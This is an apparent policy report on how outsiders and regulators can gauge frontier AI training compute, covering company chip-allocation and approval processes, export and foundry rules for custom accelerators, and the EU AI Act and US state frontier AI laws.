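Outsiders therefore try to estimate the size of a run from the model itself. They got a rare chance to check their estimates on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Many took considerably less, a detail of his post that backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below it by leaving out the later stages of training.

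Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on LessWrong, revised one of them in a reply to that post. He had guessed that the models in the Claude Opus 4 series had about 650 billion active parameters, a number that has to fit what Anthropic charges for the models and what they cost to run. He had also assumed 120 training tokens per active parameter, so the formula gave 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's statement, he changed his guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, which gives about 0.7 × 10^26 operations.

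The estimate fell by a factor of four although neither input changed by more than a factor of two. When the number of tokens is calculated as a multiple of the number of parameters, an error in the parameter count affects the estimate twice, once directly and once through the tokens. Nesov adjusted the new guess to fit Kaplan's statement, so it is not independent evidence for the statement.

Estimates based on a model's abilities also tend to be too high, but for a different reason. Outsiders learn about improvements in training methods late, if at all. Microsoft reports that MAI-Base-2 uses compute 6.3 to 12.7 times more efficiently than MAI-Base-1. An outsider who saw how good the new model was and assumed that Microsoft's training methods hadn't changed would have estimated the run at 1.5 to 3 × 10^26 operations. Kaplan likewise attributes the low figures for Claude to fast progress in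 training methods.

Overestimating a run does less harm than missing one, because it only leads a regulator to ask an unnecessary question. But Kaplan's statement covers only most of the released models. Nesov thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. If so, the statement settles the size only of runs too small for a 10^26 threshold to catch.

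Anthropic's cloud providers could check the statement against their billing records if a regulator asked. Nobody outside Google could do this kind of check for a Gemini model trained on Google's own chips.

Training runs that use less compute are also harder to find. backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because a smaller cluster is enough to train a strong model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, and thinks a model like the first Fable would still take about 10^26 operations with the newest methods.

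Kaplan wrote his post as part of a discussion about replacing compute with another measure. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. An outsider cannot infer the loss from a building or a bill either, and the companies measure it on different collections of text. Pretraining loss also doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an example from Kaplan's data, in which three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Anthropic would prefer to combine several tests of the finished models, with independent evaluators who have access to each company's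 internal processes.

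## Who inside the company decides that a large training run goes ahead?

A laboratory inside a cloud company can start a large training run only after someone allocates it the chips. At Google, Microsoft and Meta, the chief executive or people just below make that decision. These three companies and Amazon also have safety frameworks. The frameworks at Google, Meta and Amazon mainly cover the release of a model and, to some extent, its use by staff, and they do not require anyone to approve a training run before it starts.

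### Dividing scarce chips

Microsoft has been the most open about its priorities. On its January 28, 2026 earnings call, an analyst raised investors' worries about heavy spending and slower-than-expected Azure growth. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, answered that new GPUs go first to Microsoft's own products, such as its Copilot assistants for office work and programming. She said research and product development come next, and Azure customers get the remainder.

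Microsoft gave up revenue to keep chips for itself. Azure's revenue had grown by 39% in a year, and Hood also said that growth would have been over 40% if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online between July and December 2025. These figures are not enough to calculate the laboratory's share, because "over 40" is only a lower bound and some of those GPUs went to products. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, defended the choice by saying that "compute is also R&D".

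Existing contracts limit how much computing capacity the executives can take from customers, but internal teams have no such protection. Hood said that, for many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying, customers had already committed to most of the chips' useful lives, and some of the largest customers to all of it.

Most of the evidence about Amazon comes from leaks. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, relays a Business Insider report that Amazon's retail business was short of more than 1,000 servers with eight H100s each in the second half of 2024. Amazon now ranks the retail business's projects by criteria such as financial benefit per GPU. A team must show that its project has approval and is ready to start, and Amazon can take the GPUs back if another project looks more valuable. Since 2025, these teams have had to request GPUs through an internal system called Greenland. It is unclear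 whether the lab that trains Amazon's Nova models has to use it too.

In August 2026 Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a report by The Information that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had told internal engineering teams to use fewer processors and AI chips so that cloud customers would have enough. The report relies on unnamed sources, and it is again unclear whether the Nova laboratory was among those teams. If the report is accurate, Amazon put customers first during a shortage, whereas Hood had described them as last in line at Microsoft.

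Google's researchers, search business and cloud customers all want its TPUs. Current and former employees complained in *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, that researchers sometimes lose out to paying customers. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has said that Google's leaders focus on giving Google DeepMind what it needs for cutting-edge models. Both accounts can be true, because the complaints come mainly from people with projects outside Gemini. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months.

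Dai and Anna Goldie, another former researcher, also described an older system at Google Brain, a laboratory that Google merged into DeepMind in 2023. Each researcher received credits to buy time on chips, at a price that rose and fell with demand. Google still has a pool for individual researchers, but Dai said that it shrinks when the company trains a large model. Goldie said that at Google, unlike at her start-up, she would have had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". Both left to found companies, so they may judge Google's bureaucracy more harshly than colleagues who stayed.

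The newsletter ARPU reports that Pichai spends an hour each week reviewing how much compute each project and team uses. In August 2026, before Google announced the first Gemini 4 model, SemiAnalysis wrote that it no longer considered DeepMind a frontier laboratory, citing poor compute allocation and the departure of many people from DeepMind's reinforcement learning teams.

Mark Zuckerberg announced a new organization, Meta Compute, in January 2026 and said that Meta planned to build tens of gigawatts of capacity this decade, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg announces new 'Meta Compute' initiative*. Santosh Janardhan, who runs Meta's global infrastructure, and Daniel Gross, a former chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, lead it. Mann's *How Meta Is Reshaping Its Organization for an AI Computing Blitz* reports that both answer directly to Zuckerberg. Much less is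 public about how Meta divides finished capacity between its advertising systems and its Muse models.

Who approves an individual training run does not seem to be public at any of the four companies. Some runs may not need a decision from top executives. The cluster that trained Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 would be 2.5% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025. A laboratory with that much capacity could start such a run within its existing share of the company's compute, and its leaders would presumably choose what to train. A run large enough to displace other teams, like the one Dai described, would be harder to start without top executives' approval.

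### What the safety frameworks require, and when

In a frontier safety framework, a developer describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions it would then take. Some laws now require these frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of them, including Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. The Google, Meta and Amazon frameworks set out approval steps at different stages.

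Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) centers on "critical capability levels". A model reaches one when, without safeguards, it could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping a poorly funded group make a biological weapon. This version added lower levels for significant but less severe harm. Once a model reaches a level, Google may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" judges the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not identify this body.

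Google requires the same approval for some internal uses, such as automating AI research, but only if the model has reached a level for AI research or for escaping human control. Google can use a model internally without this approval if it has reached only a misuse level, such as the one for cyberattacks. To train either kind of model further, Google has to be satisfied that the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are secure enough against theft, but it does not have to show that the safeguards for deployment work.

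Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* begins earlier, with staff outlining each frontier model's expected abilities, planned uses and expected compute requirements. Meta introduced this version on April 8 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Staff then look for comparable models to get an idea of the risks and the tests they will need. The framework does not require approval of the outline, although a finding at any stage can prompt a review by senior decision-makers.

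Meta also has the strictest rule for models still in development. If further training or other work on a model could itself substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta classes the model's risk as critical and continues only once it has tested safeguards that reduce the risk. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk class. One passage allows either of them to approve deployment, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

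In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon commits to testing models during training and before deployment. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the testers report this to the Chief Security Officer, the company's lawyers and the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and make a "go/no-go decision" about the launch. Amazon's main promise is not to deploy a dangerous model publicly without safeguards, and the framework does not require separate approval for internal use.

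| Company | Before training | During training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No approval | Tests as appropriate; adequate security for a model that has reached a capability level | An unnamed body approves high-risk uses of some models | The same body approves a model that has reached a capability level |
| Meta | An outline that includes expected compute; no approval | Work on a critical-risk model continues only with tested safeguards | Probably the same approval as for release, since Meta counts internal use as deployment | The Chief AI Officer, or in one passage the Director of Alignment and Risk |
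| Amazon | No approval | Tests; dangerous results go to three senior recipients | No separate approval | Senior leadership |

No approval in the table depends on the amount of compute. Meta comes closest, because it publishes a new safety report for a significant update to a released model if the update involved a "substantial increase in computing resources". It does not say how large the increase must be, and the report comes out with the release, too late to stop the run. Google considers a model's size, among other things, when it decides whether a new version needs a full set of tests.

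In Egan and Heim's scheme for cloud providers, the amount of compute triggers the checks, regardless of what the model can do.

The companies have a good reason to wait, because there is no model to test before training, and compute doesn't reliably predict ability when training methods improve as fast as Microsoft reports for MAI-Base-2. But if tests after training show that a model is dangerous, the company already has it, and thieves could steal it or staff could use it. Meta acknowledges part of this problem in its framework, which states that people could lose control of a model with similar probability in any type of deployment, including internal use. Meta could use its outlines to make a decision before training if it made someone responsible for approving them.

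### Whether the same people allocate chips and judge risk

At Microsoft, Hood ordered the priorities on commercial and technical grounds and did not mention a risk review in her answer. Google does not say who sits on the body that approves a release, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes the people who allocate TPUs. A commentary titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the lower capability levels but calls the new governance section thin. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks of five leading developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, sometimes lack clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits.

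Amazon sends test results that indicate danger to the executive whose team built the model. That executive needs to know about them, but also has the most to gain from a launch and presumably argues for the team to get more chips. The security chief and the lawyers receive the same report, which makes it harder to suppress. "Senior leadership" makes the final decision, and that term could include whoever set the laboratory's budget.

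Meta separates the two jobs better on paper. The heads of Meta Compute manage capacity, while the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk judge risk. Meta also withholds some of its safety tests from the teams that train the model, so that they cannot tune it to pass them. But the director works under the Chief AI Officer, who must make sure the director has enough money, staff and compute, so the director depends on a superior for the resources to assess risk.

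Meta is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish and with protection from retaliation. All reports would ultimately go to the same two people, the Chief AI Officer and the director, and to an internal governance team, even if a report is about the Chief AI Officer's own decision.

Control over chips also gives a company influence over its researchers. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, told Bloomberg that researchers at the top laboratories get compute and promotions by joining the big training run, while those who stay out may get no chips. Researchers who depend on the next allocation of chips therefore have a reason not to voice doubts about a run.

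### Could allocation records replace customer records?

A company that rations chips needs some record of who asked for them and who got them. Several of these internal records resemble the information a cloud provider has about a customer.

| Record of an outside customer | Closest internal record | Evidence that it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Order for a cluster | Request for capacity | Amazon's retail business requires one, according to Data Center Dynamics |
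| Statement of purpose | Outline of a planned model and its expected compute | Meta describes it in its framework |
| Chip-hours on a bill | Compute use by project and team | Pichai reviews it weekly, according to ARPU |
| Reservation of machines | Entries in the laboratory's scheduling system | Microsoft AI describes such a system in its report on MAI-Thinking-1 |
| Payment | Spending on research compute | Microsoft includes it in its operating expenses |

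An overseer would probably learn more from a capacity request than from a customer's order. Amazon considers how complete the data is when it ranks requests, so a team has reason to explain its project fully. But teams write requests to win chips, so they will stress the financial return, which matters little to a safety regulator, and may ask for more than they need. According to an Amazon job listing, the Greenland team found 15–30% idle capacity across GPU allocation. At those rates, a team allocated 10,000 GPUs would use 7,000 to 8,500 on average, and an overseer who assumed it used them all would overestimate its work.

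Usage figures are likely to be more accurate, because other parts of the company have a reason to check them. Google Cloud had a backlog of more than $460 billion in signed contracts in May 2026 and needs TPUs to fulfill them. If DeepMind understated its use, managers at Google Cloud would want to know where the missing chips were. This rivalry gives a regulator some of the check that a second party would provide, but only on the number of chips. Managers at Google Cloud have no particular reason to care what DeepMind trains on them, and both units answer to Pichai.

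Amazon's records may come closest to those of an ordinary customer. Its framework refers to developing frontier models in AWS accounts, with extra logging of data about network traffic. AWS should therefore be able to see roughly what it sees when Anthropic trains there: how many chips the account uses, for how long, and how they communicate. Amazon also keeps the staff who build and operate its data centers away from the software that runs in them, so the people who train the models probably don't also count the machines. Microsoft's laboratory, by contrast, schedules its own jobs, so it produces many of the records an overseer would want for checking it.

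Unlike the other records, Microsoft's financial records are already examined by outside auditors, because it is a listed company. Someone at Microsoft has to divide computing costs between research and serving customers, and be able to justify the split. But the totals are far too coarse to reveal a training run. A $200 million run like MAI-Base-2 would be roughly 1% of the operating expenses that Hood forecast for the first three months of 2026, so an overseer would need the detailed entries behind the totals.

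Customer records still have two advantages over records of internal requests. A company other than the customer holds them, and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have set a minimum time for keeping records on foreign customers. The proposal set no minimum for internal requests, so a company could overwrite a request when its plans change, without intending to deceive anyone.

Internal records would be more useful if an overseer received some of them before the run began, because the company could not rewrite the overseer's copy later. Suppose Meta forecast 3 × 10^25 operations in its outline for a new model, and its usage records later showed enough chip time for 3 × 10^26 at full speed. The forecast would imply a utilization of 10%, half what Microsoft achieved with MAI-Base-1. The overseer would then know to ask about that run, because the chips might have been waiting for repairs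 or the model might have been much larger than planned.

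## Do chip-sales controls see the accelerators that cloud companies design for themselves?

An overseer could find out how much computing power a company has by counting its accelerators as manufacturers and sellers ship them. This works best for chips that one company sells to another across a border. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design accelerators for their own use, and many of these chips never go through an ordinary sale. Each chip leaves records, but private companies hold nearly all of those records. The US rule on chip manufacturing also exempts these four companies from the count it requires for smaller designers.

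### Counting chips as they change hands

Exporters of advanced chips keep records of which chips they shipped, how many, and to whom. If a shipment needs a license, the exporter must also tell BIS in advance who will receive the chips and how they will be used. BIS therefore knows the most about chips bound for countries it is concerned about. It gets no such information when Nvidia supplies a Microsoft data center in Arizona, because those chips are not exported from the United States.

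Researchers have proposed a registry of chip transfers that could fill this gap. Every accelerator would have a unique number, and each seller or reseller would report the next owner. A government could then count the accelerators each company owns, including the Nvidia chips in Arizona if the registry covered domestic sales.

A registry that records only transfers would have no entry for a chip that its designer keeps. For the registry to include such chips, the manufacturer would have to enter each one when it finishes making it. Registering chips at manufacture matters a great deal for Google but hardly at all for Microsoft's own models, because Microsoft trains them on Nvidia chips.

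### Which custom accelerators train frontier models

Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes Google's TPU program as the most mature custom AI chip program among the hyperscalers, and the TPU v7, codenamed Ironwood, as its latest generation. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on TPUs and very likely trained Gemini 4 on them too.

Companies also train large models on Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon used them alongside Nvidia GPUs for its first Nova models, and Anthropic uses rented Trainium2 chips for Claude. Amazon introduced the next generation, Trainium3, in December 2025.

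Microsoft's Maia 200 and Meta's MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) mostly run models that are already trained. Meta has used its chips mainly for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Neither chip family appears to have been used to train a frontier model.

When a government's chip count leaves out the accelerators that cloud companies design for themselves, the in-house frontier training it misses is therefore mostly Google's. Amazon also trains its own models on its Trainium chips, but Anthropic uses much of the Trainium capacity, and Amazon has billing records for that use.

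### From a design to a data center

Google's engineers decide how a TPU should work. Broadcom, an American chip company, helps turn their plans into a layout that a factory can produce, and supplies the chips to Google. TSMC in Taiwan makes the silicon. TSMC or a specialist packaging company then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data fast enough for AI work. Another manufacturer builds the packaged chips into servers, which Google installs.

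| Stage | What the records show | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip's planned speed and layout | Google and Broadcom |
| Order | Quantities, prices and delivery dates | Google and Broadcom |
| Manufacture | Number of silicon wafers, production process, customer | TSMC |
| Packaging | Number of finished chips, transistors and memory stacks in each | TSMC or the packaging company |
| Server assembly | Number of chips in each server | The server manufacturer and Google |
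| Import | Value and customs category of the shipment | The importer and US customs |
| Installation | Serial numbers, location and date of first use | Google |

The customs declaration is probably the only one of these records that the US government routinely receives. It can show that Google imported expensive computer hardware, but it is a poor indicator of the hardware's speed and does not show whether Google will use the hardware for Gemini or for search.

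It is better to count accelerators at the packaging stage than at the silicon factory, because one accelerator can contain several pieces of silicon, called dies. Tom's Hardware describes a Broadcom product that combines four compute dies, a die for input and output, and six stacks of HBM in one package. An overseer who counted the compute dies at TSMC and treated each as a separate accelerator would get four times the true number. Broadcom's packaging technology can fit up to 12 stacks of HBM and more than twice as much silicon as conventional designs, so such overcounts could become larger.

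Broadcom charges Google for the chips, so a registry that treated Broadcom as a seller would list Google as the owner of its TPUs. If Google took over Broadcom's part of the work and paid TSMC directly, it would be buying a manufacturing service for a chip it had designed itself, and a registry of sales might leave the chip out. A rule based on sales could therefore stop covering the same chips after a change in a supply contract.

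### When a TPU needs an export license

Google publishes a peak speed for Ironwood of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second. In the unit that BIS uses to compare chips, total processing performance (TPP), this is:

*4,614 × 8 = 36,912*

BIS's main performance threshold for data center accelerators is a TPP of 4,800, and an Ironwood chip has almost eight times that. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets BIS consider license applications for China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second and the exporter meets certain other conditions. BIS still presumes it will refuse applications for faster chips such as Ironwood.

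Trainium2 is much slower. Epoch AI estimates that the chips at Amazon's Indiana campus equal about 500,000 H100s. The site has about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, so each has a TPP of roughly 11,000. Amazon would still need a license to export one to China, but the chip's speed would not rule out a case-by-case review.

China is one of many destinations that require a license. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored the requirement for the country groups that BIS calls D:1, D:4 and D:5, and extended it to Malaysia and four other countries.

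The exemption for companies headquartered in the United States applies only in the five added countries. Google would apparently need a license to send TPUs to its own data center in one of the three older country groups, even though it would not be selling them. Custom accelerators therefore get no special treatment abroad. BIS can learn about them from license applications or, in the five added countries, from exporters' reports.

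If Google installs the same chip in Iowa, it needs no license and files no export report, because the chip arrives from Taiwan as an import. An Nvidia chip installed there needs no license or export report either, but Nvidia sold it to a separate company and can tell an overseer who bought it. For Google's chip, that information would have to come from Google's own records or its suppliers.

(The chips could also pass through a country that requires a license, for instance if a factory in Malaysia built the servers. BIS has an exception for manufacturing and storage by private companies, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule kept it. As BIS wrote the exception in 2025, it covers advanced chips from designers that BIS trusts, such as Google.)

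### What TSMC has to find out about its customers

The US export rule on foreign-made products applies to TSMC in Taiwan because the company makes chips with American technology and tools. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Taiwan plans to align its own controls with this rule to stop companies from sending restricted chips to China through the island.

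The most relevant American regulation for custom accelerators is the due diligence rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced the rule because a designer could lie about how fast a chip was. A contract might forbid the foundry to inspect the design files, and even with the files it can be hard to predict the finished chip's performance. A customer could also order a chip with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors, the level at which foundries were supposed to become suspicious, and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

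Foundries must now presume that a chip made with an advanced process is a controlled AI accelerator, unless they have good evidence about the designer or the finished chip. For example, a trusted packaging company can confirm that the chip has few enough transistors. If BIS trusts the designer, the foundry can rely on the designer's own statement about the chip.

BIS vets some designers and lists them by name as "approved". "Authorized" designers qualify more simply. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or certain other partner countries, have no parent company in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, and agree to give the foundry information about themselves. The foundry completes a questionnaire on each designer, covering whether the company is legitimate, whether it appears on a US government screening list, and whether anyone in the deal seems to be paying too much. This is much like Egan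 and Heim's customer verification, with the foundry in place of the cloud provider.

The foundry also sends BIS a report on its authorized designers every three months. The report lists each designer, its products and how many chips the foundry sold. An overseer could add up the sales figures to get a fairly good count of a designer's accelerators.

But the reports do not cover approved designers, and BIS's first approved list included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It also included Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek, which help other companies turn designs into chips, so TPUs are exempt from reporting whether Google or Broadcom counts as the designer. TSMC does not have to tell BIS how many accelerators it makes for Google, although it does have to report how many it makes for a small authorized company in Taiwan.

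The rule's reporting section applies only to authorized designers, and BIS says that a foundry can stop reporting on a designer once it becomes approved. One sentence in BIS's explanation of the rule suggests a broader requirement, because it refers to foundries carrying out background checks on both authorized and approved designers and reporting the results. Even if foundries must report those results for approved designers, the results need not include a number of chips.

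BIS also says it may impose reporting requirements on approved designers that raise national security or foreign policy concerns. It could presumably use this power to ask Google for its TPU numbers, but it created the power to deal with chips that might reach people who should not have them, and a TPU that Google keeps in Iowa does not fit that description well.

### What changed in November 2026

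The November rule made it harder for foundries to set the presumption aside for designers that are neither approved nor authorized and that come from places where advanced AI chips need a license. BIS wants more control over companies from those places that order chips from factories in other countries.

TSMC could previously examine some Chinese designs itself and decide that they were too slow to fall under US controls. It can no longer do this for the affected customers, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on two unnamed sources. TSMC told staff to halt affected orders that use 16-nanometer or finer processes unless the customer gets a US license. Most leading AI chips use 7-nanometer or finer processes. The customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometer chips that need no HBM or advanced packaging.

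이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the rule also sharply cut the use of approved packaging companies as a fast track, to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies in third countries. The Straits Times reports that TSMC now looks more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes. These checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in the United States.

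The change gives BIS more information about Chinese designers but no new count of American ones. A Chinese company's subsidiary in California now has to answer more questions when it orders advanced chips from TSMC, while an approved designer such as Google can order as before.

The quarterly reports may cover fewer companies in 2027. BIS has given authorized designers until December 31, 2026, to apply for approval, and after that date an applicant counts as authorized for only 180 days. If BIS approves many applicants, foundries will no longer have to report how many chips they make for those companies. This is sensible for finding companies that might divert chips to China, but it would be a serious flaw in a system for counting accelerators, because the largest owners would be missing.

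### Custom chips' share of AI compute

Custom accelerators probably provide between a fifth and a quarter of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs alone provide about 19% of the total, or some 3.7 million H100 equivalents.

Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips add about 1.0 million H100e if each provides as much computing capacity as those in Indiana. That is another 5% of the roughly 20 million H100e that buyers worldwide had acquired by the end of 2025. This estimate is rough, partly because Amazon's chip count dates from early 2026.

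| Accelerator | Estimated compute (H100e) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | 3.7 million | 19% |
| Amazon's Trainium2 | 1.0 million | 5% |
| Microsoft's Maia | No estimate | Unknown |
| Meta's MTIA | No estimate | Unknown |

The true share could be somewhat higher because Epoch AI's ownership data includes accelerators designed by Google and Amazon but not those designed by Microsoft or Meta. It also leaves out Amazon's older chips and Trainium3.

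Much less of this compute serves the designers' own frontier models. Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. TPUs provided about 1.2 million of that if they made up three quarters of DeepMind's compute, as they do in Google's fleet as a whole, or all of it if DeepMind used only TPUs. That TPU capacity was between 7% and 13% of the AI compute running worldwide, depending on how long new chips take to install, and was more than enough for a frontier training run.

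### Are these chips invisible?

BIS's records largely omit custom accelerators that stay in the United States. Some information about these chips is still public, because the companies that design them want to impress investors and cloud customers. Amazon has published the number of Trainium2 chips it has deployed, and Google publishes the speed of its TPUs.

Suppliers' accounts provide a partial check on such statements. Epoch AI bases its TPU estimates mainly on Broadcom's revenue, which outside auditors examine because Broadcom is a listed company. Google cannot simply change that figure.

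Revenue still gives only a rough estimate of chip numbers. Broadcom has other customers for custom chips, so an outsider has to guess Google's share of its sales and the cost of each TPU. Epoch AI notes that companies do not disclose exact sales for most chips, and that Nvidia has been the most informative. Epoch's 90% range for Google's total compute is about 1.6 million H100e wide, which is as much compute as DeepMind was using.

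Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA chips are the closest to being invisible, and Epoch AI offers no estimate for either. This matters less for now because the two companies do not appear to train frontier models on them. If either company started to, outsiders would know less about the size of its training fleet than they know about Google's.

As cloud companies sell more of these chips to outsiders, chip-sales controls can track more of them. Anthropic planned a large purchase of TPUs for 2026. Google would then be selling accelerators much as Nvidia does, and a registry of transfers would list Anthropic as the new owner. If Anthropic wanted some of the TPUs in a country where exports require a license, BIS would also learn of it.

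Under a lease, such as Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon, the chips still belong to the cloud company. A registry would therefore keep listing them under Google or Amazon, and only the provider's billing records would show who was training on them.

As Google supplies more TPUs to outsiders, it will have stronger reasons to publish the chips' speed and capacity, but working out how many are left for Google DeepMind will not necessarily become easier.

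TSMC and Broadcom could give a government much better figures for the total number of TPUs, because they know how many they have made and delivered. They don't know which of those TPUs Google later connected for a Gemini training run.

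## Which duties bind the developer whoever owns the machines?

The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois put duties on the company that trains a model, no matter who designed, bought or rented out the accelerators. They treat a Gemini model trained on Google's own TPUs the same as a Claude model trained on rented ones. The US federal government also had such a rule briefly, until January 2025. Under all of these rules, a compute threshold largely determines which developers are covered, and each developer measures its own compute.

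### The EU threshold of 10^25 operations

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets duties for any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the model was trained. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The count includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, even when another model generates the data.

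Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will exceed this threshold by the end of 2028. The Commission may therefore have to deal with many more developers than the handful that Egan and Heim wanted cloud providers to check.

A developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

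Under Article 52 of the Act, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and must include the information that demonstrates this. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative if the developer does not notify it, or if the model is capable but below the threshold. It must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

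Early notice would give the Commission a dated forecast that an in-house developer could not rewrite later. Recital 112 of the Act says that developers plan large training runs carefully and allocate the compute up front, so they can know in advance that a model will exceed the threshold. If Meta forecast internally that training a model it meant to sell in Europe would take more than 10^25 operations, the two weeks for notifying the Commission would arguably start then.

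The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and other information, and evaluate a model through an API or its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for a misleading answer to a request for information. For Microsoft, whose recent revenue was roughly $90 billion a quarter, 3% of annual turnover would be about $11 billion.

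### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The Act describes the safety duties only in general terms. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter commits to writing a safety framework and to sending the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model before release. The chapter's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

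Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

The Act still binds Meta. A company that hasn't signed the code must show by other means that it meets its duties, and the Commission has indicated that it may send such companies more requests for information. But Meta hasn't committed to the code's deadlines, and the Act only requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A fixed deadline would be useful for a company that trains largely on its own machines, because there is no separate cloud provider that might notice an incident first.

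### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 (2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines frontier models and frontier developers without mentioning who owns the machines. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute.

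Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A laboratory inside Google or Meta therefore counts as large even if its own revenue is small.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. When the developer releases a frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and the role of any outside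 evaluators.

California had earlier considered regulating compute providers too. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a very large model and to be able to shut down their training. SB 53 kept duties for developers but dropped those for cluster operators.

On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that put New York's RAISE Act in its final form and brought it closer to California's law (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also requires a large frontier developer to file a statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops,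 deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement must give the developer's identity and contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). A cloud provider would have collected much of this information under Egan and Heim's scheme, but in New York the developer sends it directly to the government.

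Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as largely tracking the other two laws, so the bill very probably uses the 10^26 threshold too. The bill's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

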